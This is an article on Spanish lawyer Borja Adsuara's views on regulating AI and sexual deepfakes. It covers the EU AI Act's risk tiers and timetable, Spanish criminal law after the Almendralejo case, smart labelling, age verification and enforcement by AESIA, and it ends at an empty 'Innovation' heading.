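# Borja Adsuara on the EU AI Act, deepfakes and digital regulation

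## Who Borja Adsuara is and what the AI Act requires

Borja Adsuara Varela is a Spanish lawyer, professor and consultant in digital law, which covers data protection, online platforms and, more recently, artificial intelligence. He has held two senior posts in the Spanish administration and helped draft the country's Charter of Digital Rights. At a meeting in November 2023, a regional media regulator asked him what the law could do about fake nudes made with AI. The minutes are the fullest record of his views on regulating the technology.

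The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, came into force almost nine months after that meeting. It sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose and bans a few uses. In the minutes, Adsuara bases his arguments mainly on Spain's Criminal Code and on other laws besides the Act, so any comparison with the Act depends on which law he meant and what stage each had reached.

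### From the ministry to the Charter of Digital Rights

The Consejo Audiovisual de Andalucía (Andalusian Audiovisual Council, or CAA), a regulator, introduced Borja Adsuara as a doctor in the philosophy of law and an expert in digital law, strategy and communication. He entered government much earlier. BOE's *Real Decreto 1058/2000, de 2 de junio* (2000), a notice in Spain's official gazette, appointed him director general for the Development of the Information Society in what was then the Ministry of Science and Technology.

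The government appointed him to the same post again on 31 May 2002, through BOE's *Real Decreto 496/2002, de 31 de mayo* (2002). That notice gives no reason, but the second appointment was probably meant to fix a legal problem with the first. On the day it first appointed him, the government had also exempted the post from the rule that reserved it for career civil servants. The Supreme Court struck down the exemption on 21 March 2002. A text in BOE (2002) from that May sets out a new decree to restore the exemption, and the second appointment followed within a week.

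He later ran Red.es, a public body that carries out the state's digital programmes. ESMARTCITY's *César Miralles releva a Borja Adsuara en el cargo* (2013) reported in late August that the board had replaced him with the finance director.

His next public role was helping to draft the Charter of Digital Rights, a non-binding government statement of principles. La Moncloa's *Resumen Ejecutivo Derechos Digitales* (2021), a summary from the Spanish prime minister's office, lists him among the Charter's five rapporteurs. Another was Ricard Martínez, a constitutional lawyer whom the CAA also consulted in 2023. A year after the Charter, Adsuara wrote a chapter on the right to use a pseudonym for a collective book about the Charter, according to Telos' *Bibliografía* (2025), a reading list from Fundación Telefónica's magazine.

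### What he has said, and when

*Unos Derechos Digitales para la nueva realidad*, a 2020 essay in Telos, gives the clearest view of how Adsuara reasons about law and new technology. It is almost certainly his, since its only five references are to his press columns from 2016 to 2020, four of them on freedom of expression. The essay appeared while the government's experts were still working on the Charter. Its main claim is that the internet requires no new fundamental rights, because the Universal Declaration of 1948, the Spanish constitution of 1978 and the EU's charter of 2000 already contain the necessary ones. It argues that lawmakers have to adapt how people exercise those rights online and provide the guarantees.

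The essay's argument reflects Adsuara's background in the philosophy of law. It borrows a distinction from Antonio Pérez, a Jesuit of the school of Francisco Suárez, between the material goods that the law protects, such as health, money or honour, and the formal good of liberty. On Pérez's theory, the law actually protects liberty, which can attach to different material goods at different times. If that is right, a change in technology alters the material goods involved but not the principle. This leads easily to the position Adsuara took before the CAA three years later, that existing criminal law could already deal with abuses of AI.

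The essay says little about AI itself. It argues that a charter written in 2020 had to take account of big data and artificial intelligence because the threats to citizens had changed in twenty years. In its view, the charter should not block the development of those technologies or the economy that depends on them, nor should governments or industry grant it on their own terms. The essay also criticizes the Spanish parliament for slipping a list of digital rights into the 2018 data protection law "by the back door", through amendments and without public debate. These views on rights and legislative method predate the European Commission's proposal for an AI Act, which came in April 2021.

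The CAA minutes deal with concrete cases, but they need more careful handling. The council invited four experts, one at a time, after classmates in the town of Almendralejo had spread AI-made nudes of teenage girls. Adsuara came first, on 9 November 2023. The minutes report him in the third person, under the initials BA, so the wording is the drafter's. They can support a statement that he favoured some measure, but not an argument that depends on his exact words.

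Somebody also revised the text after the November 2023 meeting. One passage treats February 2024 as already past and has Adsuara remark that Spain is late in preparing for a new European regulation, which he cannot have said in that form at the meeting. Either the drafter updated the passage or Adsuara added to it afterwards, but the minutes don't show which.

The "new European Regulation" of February 2024 in the council's summary of Adsuara's views is the Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, which governs the duties of online platforms. Readers could mistake it for the AI Act, because the document is about artificial intelligence and the summary, at the end of the interviews, doesn't name the regulation. The fuller minutes do. The DSA entered into force in November 2022 and only began to apply in full in February 2024.

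The DSA applies to the platforms that carry an image, while the AI Act applies to the companies that make AI systems and the organisations that use them in their work. The Criminal Code applies to the person who makes or spreads the image. A remark about Spain's delay over the DSA is therefore not evidence of what Adsuara thinks of the AI Act.

When Adsuara spoke to the council, the AI Act did not yet have an agreed text. The decisive negotiation, a 38-hour session under Spain's presidency of the EU Council, took place that December. The Diplomat in Spain (2024) later reported how Carlos Romero Duplá, a Spanish official who had taken part, described the result. The other three experts in the CAA's series all touched on the Act. Martínez described it as being in its final phase, the philosopher Aníbal Astobiza complained that the EU regulates too much, and the computer scientist Alicia Troncoso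 approved of stricter requirements for applications with a greater potential impact. The minutes of Adsuara's session contain nothing about the Act, but because they only paraphrase the discussion, this is weak evidence that he was indifferent to it. No dated explanation by Adsuara of the Act's risk levels or timetable has been found.

### The four levels of risk

Suarez Puga (2026), in *¿Regular Para Innovar?*, says the Act aims to harmonise the development and use of AI across the single market and to protect fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law. The European Commission explains in its questions and answers on the law that the Act applies to both public and private bodies. Most duties fall on the "provider", who develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. Some fall on the "deployer", who uses a system under its own authority. A person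 who uses AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer, which leaves many private abuses of AI to other laws.

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Officials usually explain the law in terms of four risk levels. Romero Duplá presented it this way, and the *Guía introductoria al Reglamento de IA* from AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, uses the same levels to match types of system to requirements. The Act itself does not number the levels, and a single system can fall under two of them at once.

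The Act's strictest rules are the prohibitions in Article 5. The original list had eight, including a ban on social scoring. A public or private body may not rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal traits if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. The list also bans the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases and, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, systems that infer emotions at work or in school. A 2026 amendment added nudification apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude.

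High-risk systems are legal, but they carry the heaviest duties. A system can enter this class by two routes:

- It is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law. Some medical devices are examples.
- Its purpose appears in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services.

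Software that ranks job applicants falls under the second route. Its provider must manage risks throughout the product's life, check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and logs, design the system so that a human can oversee it, and show that it is accurate and secure. The provider must also assess the system's conformity with these requirements before selling it. An Annex III system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but this exception does not apply to systems that profile individuals.

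The third level mainly concerns deception. Under Article 50, a company that offers a customer-service chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. The article also contains the rules on marking AI-generated content and disclosing deepfakes, which are images, audio or video that AI has made or altered and that falsely appear authentic.

Everything else, such as spam filters and the AI in most video games, falls into the residual class. The Act adds no specific product duties for these systems and only encourages voluntary codes of conduct. Other laws, including data protection and criminal law, still apply in full.

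### General-purpose models and fines

The Act's risk levels depend on how a system is used, which works badly for a model that can write, translate, program and produce images. The Act therefore has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Their providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

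The Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers must test these models (including with adversarial attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

The CAA document is unreliable on this point. Its introduction, written by the council and not Adsuara, says that foundation models, an earlier term for roughly what the Act calls general-purpose models, must not generate illegal content. The final Act has no such blanket rule for these models.

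The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million. Breaches of most other duties, including those for high-risk systems and transparency, carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%, and misleading the authorities carries up to €7.5 million or 1%. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two figures. The Commission itself can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3%.

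### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. Most duties for high-risk AI were originally due on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The Commission later argued that companies could not reasonably comply while the technical standards were still missing. Parliament and the member states agreed to a delay in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

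| Date | Rules that begin to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models; national fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on nudification apps |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
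| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The transparency duties kept their original date, with one exception. Under the political agreement of May 2026, generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form. In December 2026, the bans, the transparency rules and the duties for new general-purpose models all apply, but the provider of the software that ranks job applicants has another year before the high-risk duties begin. AESIA's guide and the Commission's questions and answers predate the Omnibus, so they are out of date on the high-risk deadlines but still useful on the structure of the law.

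## Whether sexual deepfakes need new law

In August or September 2023, a group of schoolboys in Almendralejo, a town in Extremadura, copied photos from the social media profiles of girls they knew, used apps to turn them into fake nudes, and shared the results in two WhatsApp groups. A juvenile court later counted twenty victims aged 11 to 15, according to *¿Es posible sancionar penalmente en España la difusión de las deepfakes pornográficas?* (Sánchez Benítez, 2025). The fakes were so realistic that, according to press reports, one girl swore to her parents that she had done nothing.

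El Cronista's *Una fiscalía busca determinar si la creación de imágenes de desnudos* reported that prosecutors had received a 200-page police file with about twenty complaints and would examine whether the images amounted to an offence. When the Andalusian council consulted Adsuara that November, he thought the Criminal Code already contained most of what prosecutors needed.

### Adsuara's argument

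According to the minutes of the Consejo Audiovisual de Andalucía, Adsuara argued that a victim suffers exactly the same damage whether the image is real or a realistic fake, because both are a terrible invasion of her privacy.

Article 189 of the Criminal Code punishes child pornography, and since 2015 it has covered realistic artificial images of minors. Adsuara thought it would be enough to extend that offence to fakes of adults. Article 197 punishes violations of privacy and mentions the use of technical devices to reproduce a person's image. He considered that wording perfectly applicable to criminal uses of AI, and concluded that lawmakers did not need to write a new law for each new technology.

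Adsuara objected to laws made for a single technology, but he was not defending the law exactly as it stood, since removing the age limit from Article 189 means amending the Criminal Code. That change adds little if Article 197 already protects an adult whose face appears on a fake nude; otherwise, adults would depend on it entirely for protection. The minutes don't show which provision he would rely on.

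### Can a fake violate privacy?

Article 197 is the weaker of the two. Jareño Leal (2024), in *El derecho a la imagen íntima y el Código penal*, argues that its first paragraph protects only images that represent the truth. On her account, people create their private lives by living them, so a third party cannot manufacture one. She compares the case to a forged letter, since whoever opens it has not read the supposed author's private correspondence. In a sexual deepfake the face is real, but the body, which would make the image intimate, is not the victim's. She also reads the offence as covering only images captured by stealth, whereas the maker of a deepfake usually has not got past any barrier, because the original photograph was openly available online.

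The history of the wording supports her. The phrase about technical devices goes back to a 1994 offence that covered people who intercepted communications, or used equipment to listen, record or reproduce images, in order to discover someone's secrets or private life. A nudification app invents a body for the girl in the photograph, so using one doesn't uncover anything about her.

Jareño Leal accepts that fakes do serious harm. A blackmailer, she agrees, can frighten a victim with a fake much as with a real picture, because other people may not be able to tell the difference. But she argues that a similar harm does not make it the same crime. She makes an exception for the reverse case, where someone takes a real sexual recording, replaces the face and adds the person's name. Spreading that recording can violate privacy because the body is authentic.

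Ricard Martínez, who also told the council that existing law was sufficient, had anticipated her objection. He expected defendants to argue that the picture was synthetic and so not the victim's image. He answered that viewers associate a real face with the naked body it is placed on, and that this violates the person's privacy even if the body is imaginary. He wanted courts to interpret the old provisions progressively.

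Spanish judges sometimes read these provisions broadly. In 2022 the Supreme Court applied Article 197 to a man who had forwarded a topless photograph that his former partner had taken and sent him, although the relevant clause covers images "obtained" with consent in a home or another place out of public view. Two judges dissented, arguing that courts may not correct a badly drafted offence by enlarging it, and Jareño Leal agrees with them. The ruling gives Adsuara some reason to hope for a broad reading of Article 197, but the photograph in that case was real, and Jareño Leal's account fits the text better.

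### What the courts have applied

On 20 June 2024, the juvenile court in Badajoz held fifteen boys responsible in the Almendralejo case for twenty offences of degrading treatment under Article 173.1 and twenty of distributing child pornography under Article 189. It gave them a year of supervised release, with training on sexuality, equality and the responsible use of technology. Sánchez Benítez, who also rejects applying the privacy offences to deepfakes, says the court needed no change in the law to reach this decision.

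So Adsuara was right that prosecutors could act, and about one of the two articles he cited. But the judgment is a limited precedent because the defence had agreed to it and nobody contested the classification. It is also little guide to cases involving adults, since Article 189 would not have applied if the girls had been 18.

Two months before the judgment, Jareño Leal had published doubts about both offences the court used. She thought "realistic images" in Article 189 probably meant wholly artificial ones, which would exclude a real girl's face on another body. A separate offence with a lighter penalty had covered altered images of minors until lawmakers repealed it in 2015. The public prosecutor's office had answered that if the law punishes images of children who don't exist, there is more reason to punish the abuse of a real child's image. Jareño Leal also thought degrading treatment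 under Article 173.1 required someone to act directly on the victim, in a way close to torture, and she preferred a charge of serious insult.

The Spanish government has since taken the opposite view on both articles. Gobierno de España's *Informe técnico sobre la posible responsabilidad penal* (2026), a February report on sexual images of minors on social networks, relies on Articles 189 and 189 bis, which cover making, sharing and possessing child pornography and promoting such crimes online. It adds Article 173.1 for serious attacks on a victim's dignity. The government cites Supreme Court rulings that a single humiliating act can be enough, and a 2025 conviction in Almería of a man who belonged to 944 Telegram groups for sharing real and fake abuse material. That court also found an offence against moral integrity. The government does not include Article 197 among the offences it proposes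 to investigate.

These cases give fairly secure grounds for applying Article 189 to fakes of minors, but they don't support Adsuara's idea of extending it to fakes of adults. The Supreme Court has justified punishing virtual child pornography as protection for childhood in general, a reason that doesn't apply when the victim is an adult. Article 189 also punishes possessing the material for private use and knowingly viewing it online, so extending all of it would make it a crime to knowingly view a fake nude of an adult online. Adsuara may have meant only people who make and spread the images, but the minutes are too brief to tell.

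### The government's proposed offence

Ensegundos.do's *España castigará los videos sexuales falsos elaborados con IA* (2025) reported that on 25 March 2025 the Spanish government agreed to create a new offence, classifying deepfakes with sexual or seriously degrading content as crimes against moral integrity. The measure was part of a bill to protect children online, but the offence would cover victims of any age.

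The proposed Article 173 bis would punish anyone who spread, displayed or passed on a realistic simulation of a person's body or voice in such a situation. The sentence would be one to two years in prison, with a minimum of eighteen months if the content reached many people online. Making or keeping a fake of an adult would still not be a crime. The bill was before Congress when Sánchez Benítez wrote, and in February 2026 the government was still referring to reforms it had set in motion.

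Sánchez Benítez comes close to Adsuara's conclusion, but for a different reason. He considers the new offence unnecessary because the offence of degrading treatment already covers the conduct and has the same maximum sentence. The draft is narrower than existing law in one respect, because it requires an intention to damage the victim's moral integrity, whereas the government reads Article 173.1 as requiring only that the person knowingly commit a humiliating act. A boy who said he had meant it as a joke might therefore have a better defence under the new article, and Adsuara told the council that minors tend to see these fakes as a game.

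Jareño Leal favours a specific offence for sexual deepfakes, though she would put it among the crimes against honour. She wants courts to classify these cases uniformly, which is hard while scholars disagree about whether to treat them as violations of privacy, insults or degrading treatment. In October 2023 the left-wing parliamentary group Sumar proposed treating deepfakes as a form of insult. She welcomed the proposal but criticised a clause that would have removed civil liability when the fake carried a clear warning.

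For adult victims, her case for a specific offence seems the stronger one. They cannot rely on Article 189, and a prosecution for insult goes ahead only if the victim pursues it. A new offence also doesn't have to be the kind of law Adsuara dislikes. The government's draft applies to images made with artificial intelligence "or other technologies", so a new method of producing them would not make it obsolete.

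### Swarm crime and the role of parents

Even a clear offence would not deal with the mass harassment of victims, which Adsuara considered the worse part of the harm. He divided these crimes into two acts. First somebody creates and spreads the image, and then a much larger number of people harass the victim over it. He thought this harassment could drive people to suicide, and he gave the example of a worker at the lorry maker Iveco. He called it a "swarm crime" (*delito en enjambre*), worse than an attack by a pack, because no court can convict thousands of people.

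He therefore put much of his hope in families. He wanted parents to understand that their children may be committing serious crimes, and that parents may have to pay compensation even if the child is too young for the courts to punish. He also pointed to case law that lets parents look into a child's private communications when they suspect a crime by or against the child. He thought public campaigns dwelt too much on the benefits of technology and needed a harsher message.

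The council's survey suggests that many parents need to hear it. In 2023, 51.2% of respondents said they used no parental controls on minors' internet access at home, yet three in four of those with minors in their care believed the children did not share personal data or watch pornography online.

The financial threat has looked less severe in practice. The Almendralejo judgment contains no mention of compensation, which surprised Sánchez Benítez, who did not know whether the families had given up their claims or reserved them for another court. The Spanish data protection agency later fined one of the boys €2,000, reduced to €1,200 because he admitted responsibility and paid voluntarily. Sánchez Benítez suspects that even this fine punished the boy twice for the same act. A civil court could award much more, but the best-known case in Spain gives parents little reason to fear a large bill.

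In its February report, Gobierno de España argues that social networks themselves could be criminally liable, both for offering tools that generate sexual images of minors and for helping to spread them. Prosecuting a company avoids the problem of pursuing large numbers of individuals, which led Adsuara to propose holding parents responsible. However, the government wrote only that such liability was possible, and the offences it considered protect minors.

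### Apps built for crime

A member of the council asked Adsuara why anyone could freely use apps such as ClothOff, one of the two that the Almendralejo boys had used, when pornography was restricted. He answered that it would be unreasonable to ban a general tool such as Photoshop for incorporating AI. He had already pointed out that the latest phones could alter or generate parts of a picture as it was taken. But he said that ClothOff and similar apps exist for committing crimes, and he thought the Criminal Code would allow the authorities to ban them and block their use in Spain, as with any device whose main purpose is criminal. He noted that the consumer ministry already blocked pages that advertised prostitution.

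This was the least controversial of his positions. Aníbal Astobiza, who told the council that the EU regulated too much, also wanted to prohibit these apps, because he thought the law should regulate products rather than the underlying technology.

The minutes don't identify the article that would support a ban. In a March 2024 decision, the Consejo Audiovisual de Andalucía (2024) suggested Article 197 ter, which can apply to people who produce programs for committing privacy offences. But if Jareño Leal is right that a fake nude is not a privacy offence, then a program that makes fake nudes is not a program for committing one, and the charge against its developer fails too.

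The power to block a site has a clearer legal basis. Judges investigating an online crime can order the provisional removal of illegal content, suspend the service that offers it, or block either one if it is located abroad. In child pornography cases, prosecutors can request blocking as a precaution. Both powers apply only when a court is dealing with a suspected crime, so they do not amount to a general ban on a type of app.

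These sites are usually foreign, as the Consejo Audiovisual de Andalucía found when it tested web apps between 12 and 26 February 2024. Its staff searched Google for sites that undress people in photographs and tried them with pictures of people who did not exist. The council gives the number of sites as 21 in one place, 18 in others and 20 in its March decision, so the proportions are approximate. No site had a reliable age check. Thirteen of 18 had no age warning, and the other five only asked users to click a declaration that they were adults. The apps did not produce realistic male bodies, which supports Adsuara's view that they have a specific purpose.

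None of the sites was hosted or registered in Spain. Toronto and Reykjavik appeared most often in the registration records, which can show an intermediary's address instead of the owner's. A Spanish judge therefore cannot order a local host to shut the sites down and has to order internet providers in Spain to block them. The sites remain available in other countries, and blocking them does not stop new ones from replacing them. The council had looked only at prominent search results and assumed that many more sites existed. The Almendralejo boys had found their apps through links on Telegram.

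Adsuara's distinction also works poorly for general tools that do the same job. Gobierno de España cites an estimate that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced more than 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Grok has many ordinary uses, so a test based on main purpose would treat it like Photoshop. That test worked reasonably well in 2023, when digitally undressing someone usually required a dedicated app.

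### The EU ban

Alicia Troncoso told the council in February 2024 that nudification apps should come off the market under the AI Act if somebody reported them. The original Act had no specific ban on them. The Digital Omnibus added one, which has applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

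Adsuara made his remarks three years earlier, so they show which apps he wanted to prohibit but not what he thinks of this rule or the Act's other prohibitions. He and the EU agree on apps like ClothOff, but whether they agree on systems like Grok depends on the legal test. A ban limited to systems designed for undressing people would be close to his position, while one that also covered general image generators without adequate safeguards would go further than he did.

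The ban does let the authorities act against a company without first proving a crime against a particular victim, which Adsuara's reading of the Criminal Code did not. It would not have applied to the boys in Almendralejo, whose use of the apps was purely personal, so Spanish courts would still have to judge them under the Criminal Code. If an anonymous operator outside the EU ignores a fine, as it may, the authorities would again have to rely on blocking the site.

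## Labelling, enforcement and the effect on innovation

Blocking a site makes sense when the site exists to break the law, but most of what parents want to keep from their children is legal for adults. For that material, Adsuara proposed labels. According to the minutes of the Consejo Audiovisual de Andalucía, he wanted them to be compulsory on digital content, as they are on food, and he thought AI could generate them. Although AI lets schoolboys make fake nudes, it would also help parents filter what their children see.

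### Smart labelling

Adsuara called the idea smart labelling (*etiquetado inteligente*). An AI system would describe what a video or image contains, and parents would set the filter to their own standards, whereas an ordinary age rating applies one judgement to every family. One family might block violence but allow nudity in art, while another might do the opposite. Adsuara, who had experience of content ratings for television and video games, told the council that several AI companies and iCmedia, a federation of media users' associations, were already working on such labels.

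The idea was technically plausible when he put it forward. Spain Audiovisual Hub's *Estudio del estado del arte del etiquetado automático de contenidos audiovisuales* (2022), hosted on a Spanish government site, described automatic labelling as a growing field in which AI could do much of the labelling. It compared pre-trained models, which have built-in categories, with models that use purpose-made ones. The choice of categories matters for Adsuara's plan because, if every platform used its own, parents would have to set a new filter for each one, and "violence" might mean a cartoon fight on one platform and a killing on another. The study's recommendations included a common system and a scheme for certifying labelling tools.

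Labelling is harder than the comparison with food suggests. A manufacturer knows what went into a tin of soup, and a laboratory can check, but an AI label is an inference, and some of its categories are matters of opinion. Ricard Martínez told the council that existing parental controls were crude and could keep children from scientific material they needed. Good descriptive labels would improve on those controls by separating an anatomy lesson from pornography. But because the labels would be compulsory, a poor classifier would repeat the old filters' mistakes everywhere.

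The scheme also depends on parents using it. Many homes don't use parental controls, and only 9% of respondents to the council's 2023 survey mentioned protecting minors from pornography as a worry about the internet. Aníbal Astobiza pointed out that some families lack the skills or education to protect their children as well as others do. These families would probably leave the filter on its default settings, and the minutes don't record who Adsuara thought should choose those settings.

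El Cronista's *El Gobierno cambia la edad para usar redes sociales* reported that a Spanish government draft law on protecting minors would regulate labels and warnings on digital products about whether their content was suitable for children. Such labels would be simpler than Adsuara's descriptions, which parents could weigh for themselves, and closer to a traditional age rating.

### Age verification

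Adsuara told the council that labels and age limits made no sense without an effective way to check age. A filter set for a twelve-year-old does nothing if the child can open another account as an adult.

Adsuara favoured electronic identification through trusted third parties, which would use a register of personal attributes to issue digital certificates that users could show to websites. He favoured it mainly for privacy, objecting that people were giving personal data, in some cases biometric data, to the large internet companies for nothing. Users would still have to trust the certifying body, since a careless design could let it learn which sites they visit.

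Martínez suggested using the phone line instead. Telecoms companies know who pays for a line but not necessarily who uses it, and he thought they could easily apply age restrictions if they recorded the user's age. The council's president said that the French regulator had got further than Spain with third-party certificates. According to the law firm ECIJA's *Legal protection for minors against inappropriate content* (2026), the Spanish government has since developed its own age-verification app, Digital Wallet Beta, which it announced in 2024 and relaunched in 2026. The relaunch suggests that Spain had still not settled how to verify age, which Adsuara's labels depend on.

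### Altered photographs and the risk of censorship

Adsuara also thought phones that alter pictures as people take them weakened images as evidence in court and as news. When someone doctors a photograph afterwards, an expert may be able to compare it with the original file, but if the phone has already changed the picture, there may be no untouched original.

In the same passage, he warned of a risk of creating censorship systems like those of autocratic regimes. The minutes don't record how he thought this would happen, but a plausible explanation is that people who can no longer tell which pictures are genuine may want an authority to decide for them.

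Adsuara saw smart labelling as a middle way between censoring social networks and relying on the regulator. The content would stay online, and parents would decide what to do about it. This reduces the danger of censorship but doesn't remove it, because whoever defines the categories of a compulsory label has considerable power. A filter that platforms switch on by default can hide a film from most of its audience without anybody formally banning it.

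### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the AI Act deals with where content comes from, so a violent film made with actors and an ordinary camera needs no label under it, even if the film is unsuitable for children. The article divides the duties between providers and deployers.

According to an AESIA leaflet on the new rules, the provider of a generator must put a machine-readable mark on synthetic text, audio, images and video, and make the mark detectable. Viewers may never see it. The Act requires the marking to be reliable only as far as is technically feasible. When a member of the council asked Astobiza about compulsory labels for AI content, he replied that AI material was harder to identify in some media than in others. Text is difficult because anyone can retype a paragraph without the mark.

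The deployer has to tell people openly that a deepfake is artificial, at the latest when they first see or hear it. AESIA's leaflet mentions three optional EU icons for the purpose. Deployers must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. There are several exceptions:

- Providers need not mark the output of a tool that only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user put in.
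- Deployers need not disclose a text if it has gone through human review or editorial control and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.
- In an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose the deepfake but can do so in a way that does not spoil the work.
- The law can authorise undisclosed uses for detecting or prosecuting crimes.

The editing exception addresses part of Adsuara's concern about phones. Software must mark a photograph if it inserts a person who wasn't there, but not if it only brightens a face. It is less clear whether replacing a closed eye with an open one requires a mark. Article 50 helps honest newspapers more than it helps courts, which can't treat an unmarked photograph as authentic because the phone may have altered it within the exception or somebody may have removed the mark.

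### A fabricated video under both schemes

Suppose a political party uses an AI generator to make a realistic video of a rival candidate admitting to taking bribes, and posts it a week before an election. Under Article 50, the generator's provider must have marked the file, and the party must state clearly that the video is artificial. Having its campaign manager review the video would not exempt the party, because the exception for human review covers only text. If the video were obvious satire, a discreet notice would be enough.

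A supporter who makes the same video as a purely personal activity is not a deployer, so has no duty to disclose that it was made with AI. The hidden mark is then the only protection Article 50 offers, and it helps viewers only if the platform reads it and shows them the result.

Smart labelling would do little about either version. The classifier would detect a man in a suit talking about money and might label the video "political speech, no violence, no sexual content". This would be accurate, and most parents' filters would let the video through, but a voter would still not know it was fake. A category for AI-made content would help only if the software could recognise a good fake or read the provider's mark.

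Article 50 requires no label on a genuine recording of a street beating, whereas Adsuara's scheme would warn parents about the violence. The AI Act has therefore neither implemented his proposal nor made it unnecessary. The two would work best together, because the provider's mark would show that content was generated or manipulated by AI, which a description of the content can't do.

### The CNMC and the Autocontrol model

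Adsuara predicted that people would argue about labels, and he doubted that the regulator could handle the work. Spain was expected to make the CNMC, its markets and competition authority, the national coordinator for the Digital Services Act (DSA). He said that the CNMC lacked resources and that Spain was late, because it had not yet amended the CNMC's statute to give it the new powers or decided what part bodies such as the Andalusian council would play.

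Adsuara proposed that each sector set up a body to settle disputes out of court, modelled on Autocontrol, the advertising industry's self-regulator. He described this as co-regulation, in which an industry body applies rules with public authorities' backing and oversight. He expected it to give everyone involved more legal certainty and save the administration much work. When the council's president asked whether Spain needed a national audiovisual council, he did not endorse the idea and said he hoped self-regulation and co-regulation would develop.

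Adsuara's evidence was that Autocontrol had almost eliminated problem advertising. The minutes contain no figures to support this, so it remains an informed opinion. He also had a stake in the policy, since the agreement with Autocontrol dates from his time as a director general. A low number of complaints would not prove the claim, because it could also mean that few people knew where to complain. A better test would compare members' adverts with those of companies outside the scheme.

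Even if he was right about advertising, the model may not work for online content. No trade body could have disciplined the boys in Almendralejo, for example. An advertiser usually has a name and reputation to protect and needs a publisher willing to run the advert, while a person who uploads a video may be anonymous and have nothing to lose.

The model suits disputes about the labels themselves much better. A documentary maker whose film has been wrongly labelled as extremely violent needs a quick correction, and a specialist body could probably provide one faster than a court. The DSA already allows out-of-court bodies to handle disputes between users and platforms, but their decisions are not binding. The national coordinator also has to certify these bodies, so Adsuara's answer to a weak regulator still depends on that regulator.

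### Who enforces the AI Act in Spain

The Spanish government chose to rely mainly on AESIA for the AI Act. The cabinet approved a bill on supervision and fines on 26 May 2026, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026). The Congreso de los Diputados published the text on 12 June as *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026).

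The bill would make AESIA responsible for Article 50, for most high-risk uses in education and employment, and for any duty not assigned to another authority. The data protection agency, the governing body of the judiciary and the Bank of Spain would each supervise systems in their own fields. Anyone could report a suspected breach to AESIA, which would have ten working days to pass the complaint to the right authority. The bill also addresses the kind of weakness Adsuara saw in the CNMC. If an authority that supervises certain regulated products lacks the money, staff or technical means to oversee AI, AESIA would take over until that authority had them, though this would help only if AESIA had enough resources itself.

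Under the bill, a provider that fails to mark synthetic content, or a deployer that fails to disclose a deepfake, would commit a "serious" infringement. The maximum fine would be €7.5 million or, for a company, 1% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower figure could apply. These limits are well below the Act's ceiling for breaches of the transparency rules. A company with a turnover of €2 billion would risk a fine of up to €20 million under the bill, compared with €60 million under the Act. Public bodies would receive a warning and an order to correct the problem instead of a fine.

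The bill mistakenly cites paragraphs 1 and 5 of Article 50 for the provider's duty to mark synthetic content, a duty set out in paragraph 2. A company facing a large fine would probably argue in court that the law had not defined the infringement properly. The bill also lists only the eight original prohibited practices, so it would need amending before anyone could be fined under it for breaking the ban on nudification apps.

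Enforcement would also be slow. The authorities would have eighteen months to decide a serious case, by which time the election in the example would be long over. They could take provisional measures sooner, including restricting or withdrawing an AI system, but withdrawing the system would not remove a video already circulating.

The AI bill has almost certainly lapsed. Congress had set 30 June as the deadline for amendments, and the parliamentary term ended a few months later. *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026), an article by the Spanish transparency organisation Civio, reported on 5 October that more than 300 pending initiatives would lapse as a result. The AI bill had by then been before Congress for less than four months. The draft law on protecting minors, with its product labels, will also have lapsed unless parliament passed it first.

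The government said when explaining the bill that only a law passed by parliament could define the infringements and give authorities the power to impose fines. If so, Spanish companies now have a duty to disclose deepfakes, but AESIA can't fine them for ignoring it. Adsuara had made a similar complaint about the DSA, because the European rules arrived before Spain had given its regulator the necessary powers. He was not talking about the AI Act, but Spain's experience with it gives his complaint more weight.

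### Innovation

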